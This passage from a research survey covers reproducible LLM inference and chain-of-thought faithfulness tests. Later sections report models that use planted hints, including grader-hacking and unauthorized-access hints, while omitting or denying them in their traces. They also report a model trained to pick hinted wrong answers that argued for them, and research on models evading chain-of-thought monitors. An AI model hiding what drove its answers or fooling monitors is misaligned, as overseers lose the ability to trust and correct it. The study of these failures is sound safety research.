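Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and all the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that the order of addition varies because a GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. If timing affected the order, some of the results should have differed.

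Timing matters for atomic adds, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The forward pass, the calculation that turns the text so far into logits, normally contains no atomic adds. A batch often contains enough work for each core to compute complete sums by itself. When several cores do share a sum, the kernel can store their partial results and add them in a fixed order with little overhead. Atomic adds are more common in training, for example in some programs that calculate how to adjust the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones.

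The evidence favours batch size over timing as the cause. Timing could make the nurse's answer vary even if she were the only user. If batch size is responsible, however, a server that receives the same requests in the same batches will always return the same answers, and ordinary processors without thousands of threads will have the problem too. This does not undermine the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who changed the batch size and the hardware, both of which alter the order of addition regardless of thread timing.

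Random sampling needs a separate fix. According to *LLM-42*, the standard sampling function in the PyTorch programming library is not reproducible when a server batches requests. SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, replaced it with a function that derives random numbers from each request's own seed.

### Different hardware and expert routing

Changing the hardware can also change the arithmetic, because a different GPU may use other kernels, or instructions that add numbers in a different order. In the BF16 tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPU type had little effect. For the smaller reasoning model on MATH500, the probability of the top token had an average standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points on Nvidia's A100 and 0.36 on its L40S.

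The number of GPUs can affect the output because operators often split a large model across several of them (tensor parallelism). Each GPU computes part of a sum and the GPUs combine their parts, so two GPUs group the numbers differently from four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes this difference with kernels that always add in the same tree-shaped order, both within a GPU and between GPUs. These kernels gave bit-for-bit identical results for different numbers of GPUs.

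Many large models also contain "experts", alternative sets of parameters, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If two experts score almost equally, noise could change which one the router picks. The token would then pass through different parameters, a much larger change than a rounding error. Some designs also cap the number of tokens an expert can accept, so another user's tokens could displace the nurse's even if the arithmetic were exact. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists such caps among the obstacles to extending its deterministic system to these models. Still, the model in the Feynman experiment uses experts, and its 1,000 answers were identical once the kernels were batch-invariant.

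### What the noise does to reinforcement learning

Numerical noise can also interfere with training. In reinforcement learning, a fast inference engine usually generates the model's attempts, while a separate program, the trainer, calculates how to adjust the parameters. Even with the same parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because their kernels differ. The standard method assumes that these probabilities are identical, a condition called on-policy training.

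For example, suppose two tokens are equally good and the trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but the engine picks the first one 52% of the time. When a token appears in a successful attempt, training pushes its logit up relative to the other's by an amount proportional to 0.5. If the engine picked each token half the time, these pushes would cancel on average. At 52%, they average 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02 in favour of the first token, although it is no better. In failed attempts, the push goes the other way. Importance weighting corrects the bias by multiplying each push by the trainer's probability for the token divided by the engine's. The weights here are 0.50/0.52 and 0.50/0.48, which bring the average back to zero.

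Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the average update at a given point in the text as

E[a·s] = E[a] × E[s] + Cov(a, s)

Here s is the push from the chosen token, a is how much better than average the attempt is expected to be after that token, and E[·] is the average over the engine's choices. The covariance is the useful part because it favours tokens that lead to better results. The product E[a] × E[s] is a drift that would be zero if the engine and the trainer agreed, because E[s] would then be zero.

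Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on mathematical problems. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the gap between the engine's and the trainer's probabilities jumped. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also when the engine and the trainer produced identical bits, which kept the gap at exactly zero. The comparison is good evidence that the mismatch can ruin a training run, although one run of each kind can't show how often this happens. It also shows that importance weighting can prevent the collapse without bitwise agreement.

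The engine may also be using old parameters, because many systems let the trainer move ahead while the engine is still writing. Li and colleagues separate the two causes by calculating a third probability, using the engine's old parameters and the trainer's arithmetic:

log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

Here q is the engine's probability, and the two p's are the trainer's probabilities with the new and old parameters. The first bracket measures the lag, which grows as training continues. The second measures the numerical discrepancy, which stayed roughly constant in the experiments.

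In one experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on number puzzles for 40 steps. With an ordinary 16-bit engine, its accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. With an engine that stored its numbers in 8 bits (quantization), accuracy reached 26.4% without a correction, 43.2% with importance weighting, and 46.5% with the average push subtracted instead. Accuracy was much lower when the engine kept its initial parameters throughout, at 0.2% without a correction and 32.0% with the best one.

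The 16-bit engine was the baseline, so these figures don't measure the harm from ordinary 16-bit rounding. They suggest such rounding is tolerable over 40 steps, but a collapse could still occur in a longer run.

### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order no matter how many other requests are processed with it. Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers.

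Normalization, which rescales a list of numbers by their typical size, is the easiest operation to make independent of batch size. The kernel gives each token's list to a single core, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the work the same way for every batch size.

Attention is harder, because the calculation for each new token runs over all the earlier ones. The server keeps intermediate results for those earlier tokens in the KV cache. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250, but into a different number when more or fewer cores are free. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always make three full pieces and one of 232.

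The kernel must also treat cached and new tokens alike. Suppose it works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes five blocks (three and two), while handling all 128 tokens together takes four, so the additions would be grouped differently.

Fixed arrangements are slower because no single one is best for every batch. The measured cost varies widely:

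| Test | Default | Batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: time to answer 1,000 requests with Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 26 s | 42 s (55 s before improvements to attention) |
| *LLM-42*: output for 11 simultaneous requests to Llama 3.1 8B | 931 tokens per second | about 415 tokens per second |
| *LLM-42*: median time to complete an answer, with 18 requests arriving per second | 2.84 s | 10.6 s |
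| Zhao and colleagues: one step of generation for 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |

The first and last rows use vLLM, another open-source inference engine, and the other two use SGLang. In the test with 11 requests, only one needed a reproducible answer, but the engine had to switch the whole batch to the slower kernels. *LLM-42* reports that throughput fell by 56% as a result. When thousands of requests were available from the start, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% for vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

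The larger figures come from researchers proposing faster alternatives, who have a reason to look for cases where the existing method does badly. The figures also depend on how well engineers have tuned the kernels. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab's kernels were about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, while *LLM-42* measured a 63% loss of speed with the same group's kernels on a matrix from Llama 3.1 8B.

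Some of the slowdown from making outputs reproducible is avoidable. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 has two attention kernels that divide the work among cores differently but add the numbers in the same order. The results are identical bit for bit, so its engine can use whichever kernel is faster.

### Checking tokens afterwards, or keeping the batch the same size

*LLM-42*, from January 2026, avoids most of the slow kernels by using a weaker property that ordinary kernels already have. Most ordinary kernels change the order of addition when the batch size changes, but not when a request moves to another position in a batch of the same size. They therefore always give a request the same result if the number of tokens in the calculation is fixed.

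The system first generates tokens using whatever batch the server has. It then feeds a fixed number of them back through the model in a single pass to check whether it gets the same tokens. Suppose it has generated three tokens since the last confirmed one. If the check reproduces all three, the system accepts them and a fourth generated by the check. If only the first matches, the system keeps it, takes the second from the check, discards the third and resumes from there. It also overwrites the KV cache with the values from the check, since noise left in the cache could change later tokens even when the current ones match. Every check yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

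Checking tokens in short windows uses the GPU inefficiently, but a mismatch in a long window wastes more work. In one test, the system had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with a window of 32 tokens and 46.4% with a window of 256. Checking short windows from several requests together mostly avoids both problems.

Only requests that require determinism go through the check. In the test with 11 requests, the system produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for the ordinary engine. Even when every request required determinism, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. However, the prototype briefly halts all requests during each check, and it can't reuse the KV cache between turns of a conversation. The second limitation would be a serious drawback for agents, which resend a long history at every step. The performance tests cover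 only one small model.

CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in a batch of exactly 256 slots, filling any empty slots with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But when few people are using the server, most of the computation is wasted. With one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 slots. It is better suited to large evaluations and reinforcement learning than to a chat service with little traffic.

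The argument that CoRun is deterministic rests on how the kernels behave. The direct test was brief, with 32 prompts for each of three models and at most eight tokens of output. Noise rarely changes the text within so few tokens, but the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which is a much more sensitive check than comparing the text.

### Making the rounding errors smaller

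Higher precision reduces the effect of the order of addition without changing the order itself. Yuan and colleagues report that running a model entirely in 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the memory and time it needs. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts each layer's parameters to 32 bits just before using them. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference but shouldn't save much time, because every calculation still runs in 32 bits.

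With LayerCast, the smaller reasoning model scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in all six combinations of GPU count (two or four A100s) and batch size, while its accuracy in BF16 ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. Fewer than 3.4% of the outputs diverged with LayerCast.

That is enough for most benchmark comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee identical bits. A close enough tie between candidate tokens can still flip, and a long enough trace will probably contain one. LayerCast doesn't depend on a fixed batch size or number of GPUs, though. A batch-invariant kernel completely removes the effect of other users' requests, but it doesn't prevent differences when the operator changes the hardware.

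### A stricter definition, and engines that fail it

Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in one pass or in pieces, and it may reuse cached results from an earlier request that began with the same text. In a September 2026 paper, Qin and colleagues propose a definition of determinism that covers all of these variations.

Fix the model, the number formats, the software and the hardware. Take any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampler, including its seed. They may arrive at different times, on servers with different loads and different cached data. If the first request yields logits and tokens (ℓ₁, y₁), (ℓ₂, y₂), … and the second yields (ℓ′₁, y′₁), (ℓ′₂, y′₂), …, the engine is deterministic if

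ℓᵢ = ℓ′ᵢ in every bit, and yᵢ = y′ᵢ, for every position i that both requests reach

The definition doesn't require either request to finish, and it allows the engine to schedule them however it likes.

The researchers tested the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 against this standard, each with two versions of the attention kernel, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed every comparison. SGLang with Triton failed nearly all the tests that compared generating a text token by token with reading the same text as a prompt. With Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, every combination failed some tests of every kind. The table shows how many pairs of logits matched exactly:

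| Engine and attention kernel | Different batches | Prompt in pieces | Generated or read as prompt | Cached or recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
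| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The failures in the first column are the most surprising, because the modes are meant to make outputs independent of the batch. Qin and colleagues traced some of them to how FlashAttention 3 handles layers that use only a limited stretch of the preceding text. The length of the longest text in the batch determines whether the kernel applies the limit, which affects how it divides the work. A long request from another user can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one.

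These counts are a poor guide to how often a user would see different text, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths close to the points where kernels change their behaviour, and a pair failed if a single bit differed. Qin and colleagues also caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, since an engine may not be designed to cover every kind of variation. The results apply to those two releases, and later ones may behave differently. But the mismatches show that turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical results, so anyone who needs them should test the particular model and kernel.

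### What Vosti's proof covers

Vosti, the group's own engine, matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. Tests can't cover every possible schedule, so the researchers also wrote a two-part proof.

One part of the proof covers the software that schedules requests and manages the cache. Its central claim is that every cached value equals the one the model would compute from the same text with an empty cache. The proof shows that if this is true before a step, it is still true afterwards. The logits therefore depend only on the request's own text, so two identical requests with the same sampler state get the same first token. The same reasoning applies to each later token. A program called Verus checked this part of the proof, which takes about 65,000 lines for 14,000 lines of code.

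In the other part, an automated checker compares two runs of the same kernel, for example one with a token in a large batch and one with that token alone, and verifies that both apply the same operations in the same order to equal inputs. Attention needs an extra step, because a run on a longer text may include blocks that lie after the token. The checker shows that these blocks don't change the running totals in Vosti's kernel. In vLLM's Triton kernel, however, such a block could reset a stored value and change later rounding.

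The proof depends on parts that nobody has verified. It assumes that the compiler and the GPU carry out the operations as written, that the checker translates the code correctly, and that the two parts of the proof fit together as intended. It also assumes that the attention calculation never produces infinite or undefined values, which Vosti doesn't check at runtime. The successful tests make these assumptions more credible, but only for the configurations tested.

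Vosti also runs only on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which excludes many of the largest open models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but processed prompts more slowly. In a simulated agent workload, it finished sessions sooner than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but later than SGLang's deterministic mode or either engine's default mode.

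### What identical bits leave open

A deterministic engine can still give wrong answers. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine whose logits are always zero would satisfy their definition. Vosti's proof compares the engine with itself, not with a correct implementation of the model, so it would miss a bug that had the same effect in every run. Even a flawless implementation would reproduce an arithmetic error that the model had learned to make. The nurse would see the same wrong dose each time, and the repetition might make her more confident in it.

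The guarantees also hold only while the hardware and software stay the same. Vosti's covers one fixed configuration. CoRun's excludes changes to the type of GPU, the kernel version, the number format and the number of GPUs that share the model. The tree-shaped order of addition removes the dependence on the number of GPUs, but not on their type. An auditor who wanted to check the nurse's answer bit for bit would therefore need the provider's exact kernels and number format, on the same type of GPU. With any other set-up, the auditor's logits would probably differ from an honest provider's in their last digits.

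## Faithfulness tests that change the prompt

A reproducible trace can still be unfaithful. Researchers can test for this by changing one thing in the prompt, without looking inside the model. If the answer changes as a result, they know one of its causes and can check whether the trace mentions it.

### The hint design

In the standard test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option and count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint. The faithfulness rate is

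F = (switches to the hinted option with a trace that acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Suppose the nurse's question comes with four possible doses, and the model correctly picks A, 11.25 ml. The researchers add the sentence "A senior pharmacist thinks the answer is C", and the model now picks C, 13.5 ml. A faithful trace would show that the pharmacist's opinion influenced the choice. An unfaithful one might contain the wrong syrup strength, 100 mg per 5 ml, and the calculation 270 ÷ 20 = 13.5, with no mention of the pharmacist.

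The design comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that such cues changed models' answers but rarely appeared in the reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist explains the logic in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. If a question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, much the same reasoning should lead to the same answer. Turpin's group compared cases that differed in a cue, and the answers differed although none of the traces mentioned the cue. The comparison is only approximate, because a cue can change the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

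### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the best-known experiments of this kind. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on questions from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), with hints added to the prompts. Some hints pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one. They took six forms: a professor's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, grading code, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

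Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For the more worrying hints, such as the note about unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful traces were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so a preference for short explanations can't account for the omissions. Faithfulness tended to be lower on harder questions.

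The team then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only the results. They expected the model to rely more on its written reasoning and so disclose more of it. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA in relative terms, but it levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

In a further experiment, the model was rewarded for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its traces. In many traces, it argued for the wrong answer instead.

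These rates may still be an improvement on those of earlier models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

### Switches that the hint did not cause

A switch to the hinted option doesn't prove that the hint caused it. Answers often vary between runs, and even on a deterministic server, an irrelevant extra sentence can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. In such cases, omitting the hint from the trace is correct, but the basic count classifies the trace as unfaithful.

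Chen and colleagues estimate how often this happens from switches to options that no hint pointed to. Let n be the number of options, p the share of cases in which the model moves to the hinted option, and q the share in which it moves to a different, unhinted option. The method assumes that a chance switch is equally likely to land on any option other than the original answer. The n − 2 unhinted options together receive q, so each receives q/(n − 2), and the hinted option should receive the same amount by chance. The share of switches that the hint caused is therefore

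α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p)

and the corrected faithfulness rate is F/α, with a maximum of 1.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, the model's first answer is never the hinted option. With the hint, 790 answers stay the same, 150 move to the hinted option and 60 move to one of the other two. The model switches to each unhinted option 30 times on average, so about 30 of the 150 switches to the hinted option would have happened anyway, leaving 120, and α = 1 − 0.06/(2 × 0.15) = 0.8. If the model acknowledges the hint in 48 of the 150 traces, the raw rate is 32% and the corrected rate is 48/120, or 40%. The calculation also assumes that the model did not credit the hint in the traces for any of the 30 chance switches.

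The correction fails if chance switches favour one option. Suppose that without a hint, the model picks A in 60% of runs and C in the other 40%. Even if a hint towards C has no effect, the model will answer A the first time and C the second in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases. Because it never moves to B or D, q is zero and the formula corrects nothing. This is most likely when the hint points to the right answer, since a model that got a question wrong once may get it right on a second attempt. Running the unhinted question many times would reveal the problem, but would take more compute.

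*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful traces, reduces chance switches by using only questions that the model first answers correctly and only hints that point to wrong answers. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. If the nurse's question had no list of options, for instance, very few runs would arrive at exactly 13.5 ml by chance. However, the results apply only to questions the model can already answer.

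### Twelve open-weight models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace depended on the hint. It gave these rates for the five hints that consisted of text:

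| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Switches to the hinted answer | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical information | The answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
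| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |

The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had almost no linear relationship with faithfulness. The study compared an older model with a newer one in two families. The newer model had the higher rate in both (89.9% against 74.8% for DeepSeek, and 68.3% against 56.3% for Qwen), but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

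Young ran each unhinted question only once and did not correct for chance switches. This matters most for hints that rarely work. Each hint was used in 5,976 runs, so if the model had switched to the hinted answer by chance in 2% of them, about 120 switches would be due to chance. They would make up 4% of the switches for the unethical hint but 18% for the consistency hint. Removing them would raise the two rates to about 82% and 44%, so chance switches at that level would explain only a small part of the gap.

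DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is almost twice the 39% that Anthropic reported. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible changes to the hosted model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The two studies differ in all three, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

### The trace and the final answer

People who use a model often see only its final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the answers separately for words associated with each hint, using 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which the model chose the hinted wrong answer:

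| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Models differed greatly in how often keywords appeared in the trace but not in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had keywords in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases had keywords in the trace alone.

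Reading the trace clearly helps a reader learn about a hint, but the 55.4% figure probably overstates how often a model disclosed a hint in its trace and then left it out of the answer. The keyword list for the consistency hint includes "consistent", and the one for grader hacking includes "evaluation". Both words are common in ordinary reasoning, so a trace of several thousand tokens is much more likely than a short answer to include them by chance. Keyword searches can also miss paraphrases, so the size and direction of the overall error are uncertain.

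The title implies that the models withhold something they know, which the data can't establish. The prompt required each model to select exactly one answer, and a brief reply might omit the hint for the same reason it omits the rest of the working. Either way, if the hospital's software displayed only "C, 13.5 ml", the nurse would not learn about the pharmacist's suggestion, even if the model's trace mentioned it.

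### How the judge affects the rate

A trace might read, "The professor suggests C. Let me check", followed by an independent argument for C. It mentions the hint but doesn't include a statement that the answer relied on it. Whether it counts as faithful depends on who or what judges it.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 switches. A search for 38 text patterns gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. A two-stage method, which accepted any pattern match and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is questionable because it matches the average of the paper's rates for individual models, but the rates for individual hints average about 82%.

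The two-stage method and Claude differed most on the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The two-stage method classified 97.3% of those traces as faithful, and Claude classified 53.9% as faithful. The two-stage method found an acknowledgement that Claude did not in 883 traces, and the reverse happened in two. They agreed on 56.5% of the traces, barely more than the 53.7% expected by chance given those rates. For the grader hint, their rates were only 2.9 percentage points apart.

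The choice of judge can also change which model appears most faithful:

| Model | Two-stage method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st of 12) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

These results contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the relative rankings are stable across the two methods. Some conclusions hold when the judge changes, such as Seed-1.6-Flash's last place, but the conclusion that Qwen3.5-27B is more faithful than OLMo-3.1-32B does not.

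Claude's stricter question is closer to what the test is supposed to measure, since the sample includes only cases where the answer moved to the hint. But its verdicts may still be wrong, and Young checked the methods only against each other, not against human labels. In a separate study by Zaman and Srivastava, a different model judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, which leaves enough errors to shift a faithfulness rate by many points. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's instructions, and comparing rates from different studies is even riskier.

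### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

People rarely include a misleading hint, such as a fake answer key, in their questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting one. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction.

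In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and compared the two hemispheres in its trace. When the places were swapped, the correct answer was "yes", but the model said "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In the trace for the swapped question, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these traces might find its argument persuasive.

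The researchers tested 15 models and one without chat training on 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the share of "yes" answers was at least 5 points away from 50%.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that general tendency.

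These conditions exclude most contradictions caused by run-to-run variation. If a model answered "no" ten times to one question and five times to the reverse question, the pair would only just meet the first condition. The researchers also collected 100 answers per question from the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the pairs they had flagged still qualified.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest unfaithfulness rate, at 13.49%, while DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without extended reasoning and 0.04%, or two pairs out of 4,834, with a short reasoning budget. Part of this improvement may come from declining to answer, since the short-budget version answered "unknown" at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a much larger budget, that share fell to 6.5% and the unfaithfulness rate rose slightly.

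These percentages are not comparable with hint-test results. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, including the many on which the model had no reason to contradict itself, whereas hint tests divide only by the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude's result of two pairs in 4,834 and its 25% acknowledgement rate could therefore both be accurate.

The contradictions might also arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls. Each trace might then accurately describe reasoning from different facts. In a median of 52% of the unfaithful pairs, the facts changed without a switch of argument, so this explanation is possible for about half of them. In another 18%, only the argument changed, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the model's bias in its internal state before it began to reason, but they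 call this evidence preliminary.

Ambiguous questions are another possible cause. An earlier, less carefully filtered version of the test gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The researchers estimate that about 2% ambiguity remains. If that means 2% of all pairs, ambiguity alone could explain the most faithful models' rates, but not GPT-4o-mini's.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also uses a wider range of counterfactual experiments rather than relying on a single planted hint. In these experiments, some of Qwen3-8B's traces gave a wrong reason for the model's choice. Others gave no false reason but omitted so much that a reader couldn't have predicted what the model did.

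### What a silent trace shows

A trace that leaves out an influential hint is incomplete. It is also unfaithful under Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires a trace to disclose every relevant cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reject that conclusion. They argue that any explanation in words has to compress a vast amount of computation, so the steps it includes may be accurate even if it omits a cause.

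In the nurse's example, the pharmacist's opinion might have made the model misread the syrup's strength and so calculate 13.5 ml. The written calculation would then be a real cause of the answer, and the nurse could catch the mistake by checking the label. Or the model might have settled on 13.5 ml first and invented a strength to match. The two traces could be identical, and the hint test would count both as unfaithful.

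In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiments, which used three small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of the switches as unfaithful, but other tests, which alter the trace or the model, classified many of the same traces as faithful. They also found that a trace can carry some of a hint's influence without mentioning it. Both findings support their claim that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove a trace unfaithful.

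Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is weaker. They suggest that many traces that omit the hint are merely incomplete, because sampling more traces can make a mention more likely. They generated 128 answers to each question, kept those that switched to the hinted option, and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. This measure, faithful@k, uses the pass@k formula but counts acknowledgements instead of successes. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or a visual mark, extra samples made little difference.

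But the probability of at least one mention rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each trace had a 13.4% chance of mentioning it, a set of 16 would include at least one mention 90% of the time. The measure shows that the model can acknowledge the hint, but not that the traces that omit it are faithful, and it is little help to a nurse who reads only one trace.

A trace that doesn't mention a cue is also hard to interpret when the model's answer doesn't change. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* by Austin Meek and colleagues reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many of those traces didn't mention the cue. The paper counts these omissions as hidden unfaithfulness, but they are accurate if the cue had no effect on the model's reasoning.

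William Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) extends Chen and colleagues' experiments by instructing models to comment on anything unusual in the prompt. Models denied relying on hints even though they were allowed to use them and the experiments showed that they did. This is harder to excuse than an omission, because compression can explain why a trace leaves out a hint but not why it denies using one. Still, the word "lie" goes further than the evidence, since a model might give a false account of itself without intending to deceive.

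Incompleteness alone may limit how far a reader can trust a trace. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that about 21.7% relied on traces as explanations in ways that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. They recommend further checks before using a trace this way. Zaman and Srivastava's results are compatible with that advice, because a trace with accurate steps can still omit the cause a reader most needs to know.

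### Tasks that need written reasoning

Most hints in these experiments are easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can choose C without writing any reasoning in its trace. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its study and suggests that on harder tasks a model may have to reveal its reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this idea in August 2025. It gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell from the trace that a model had used the clue. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect its use. For example, a clue might give the answer as the result of a long calculation instead of naming option C. A model that couldn't do the calculation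 internally would have to write out the steps, which would reveal the clue.

Scott Emmons and colleagues make a similar argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish traces that rationalise an answer from traces that are part of the computation. When they made the harmful behaviour from earlier experiments difficult enough to require written reasoning, the models revealed it in their traces. Models could learn to disguise it only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

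These results are compatible with the low acknowledgement rates because they concern different tasks and a weaker requirement. A monitor only has to detect that a model used a clue, while a hint test measures whether the trace acknowledges using it. Traces are therefore more useful for catching a complicated plan than for finding a simple bias. Their usefulness also depends on the model, since a calculation that one model has to write out may be easy for a more capable one to do internally.

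## Faithfulness tests that change the reasoning trace

Researchers can also keep the question the same and edit the trace. If the answer depends on the written steps, changing the steps should change the answer. In the nurse's example, a researcher could replace "18 × 15 = 270" with "18 × 15 = 280" and let the model continue. An answer of 11.67 ml would show that the model used the written figure, while 11.25 ml would suggest that it reached the dose another way.

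A trace can leave out something that influenced the answer even when editing the trace changes the answer. For example, the pharmacist's opinion might lead the model to write down the wrong syrup strength without mentioning the pharmacist. Editing the arithmetic would still change the answer. Some answers change between runs without any edit, so these tests need unedited runs for comparison, as hint tests do.

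### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four edits:

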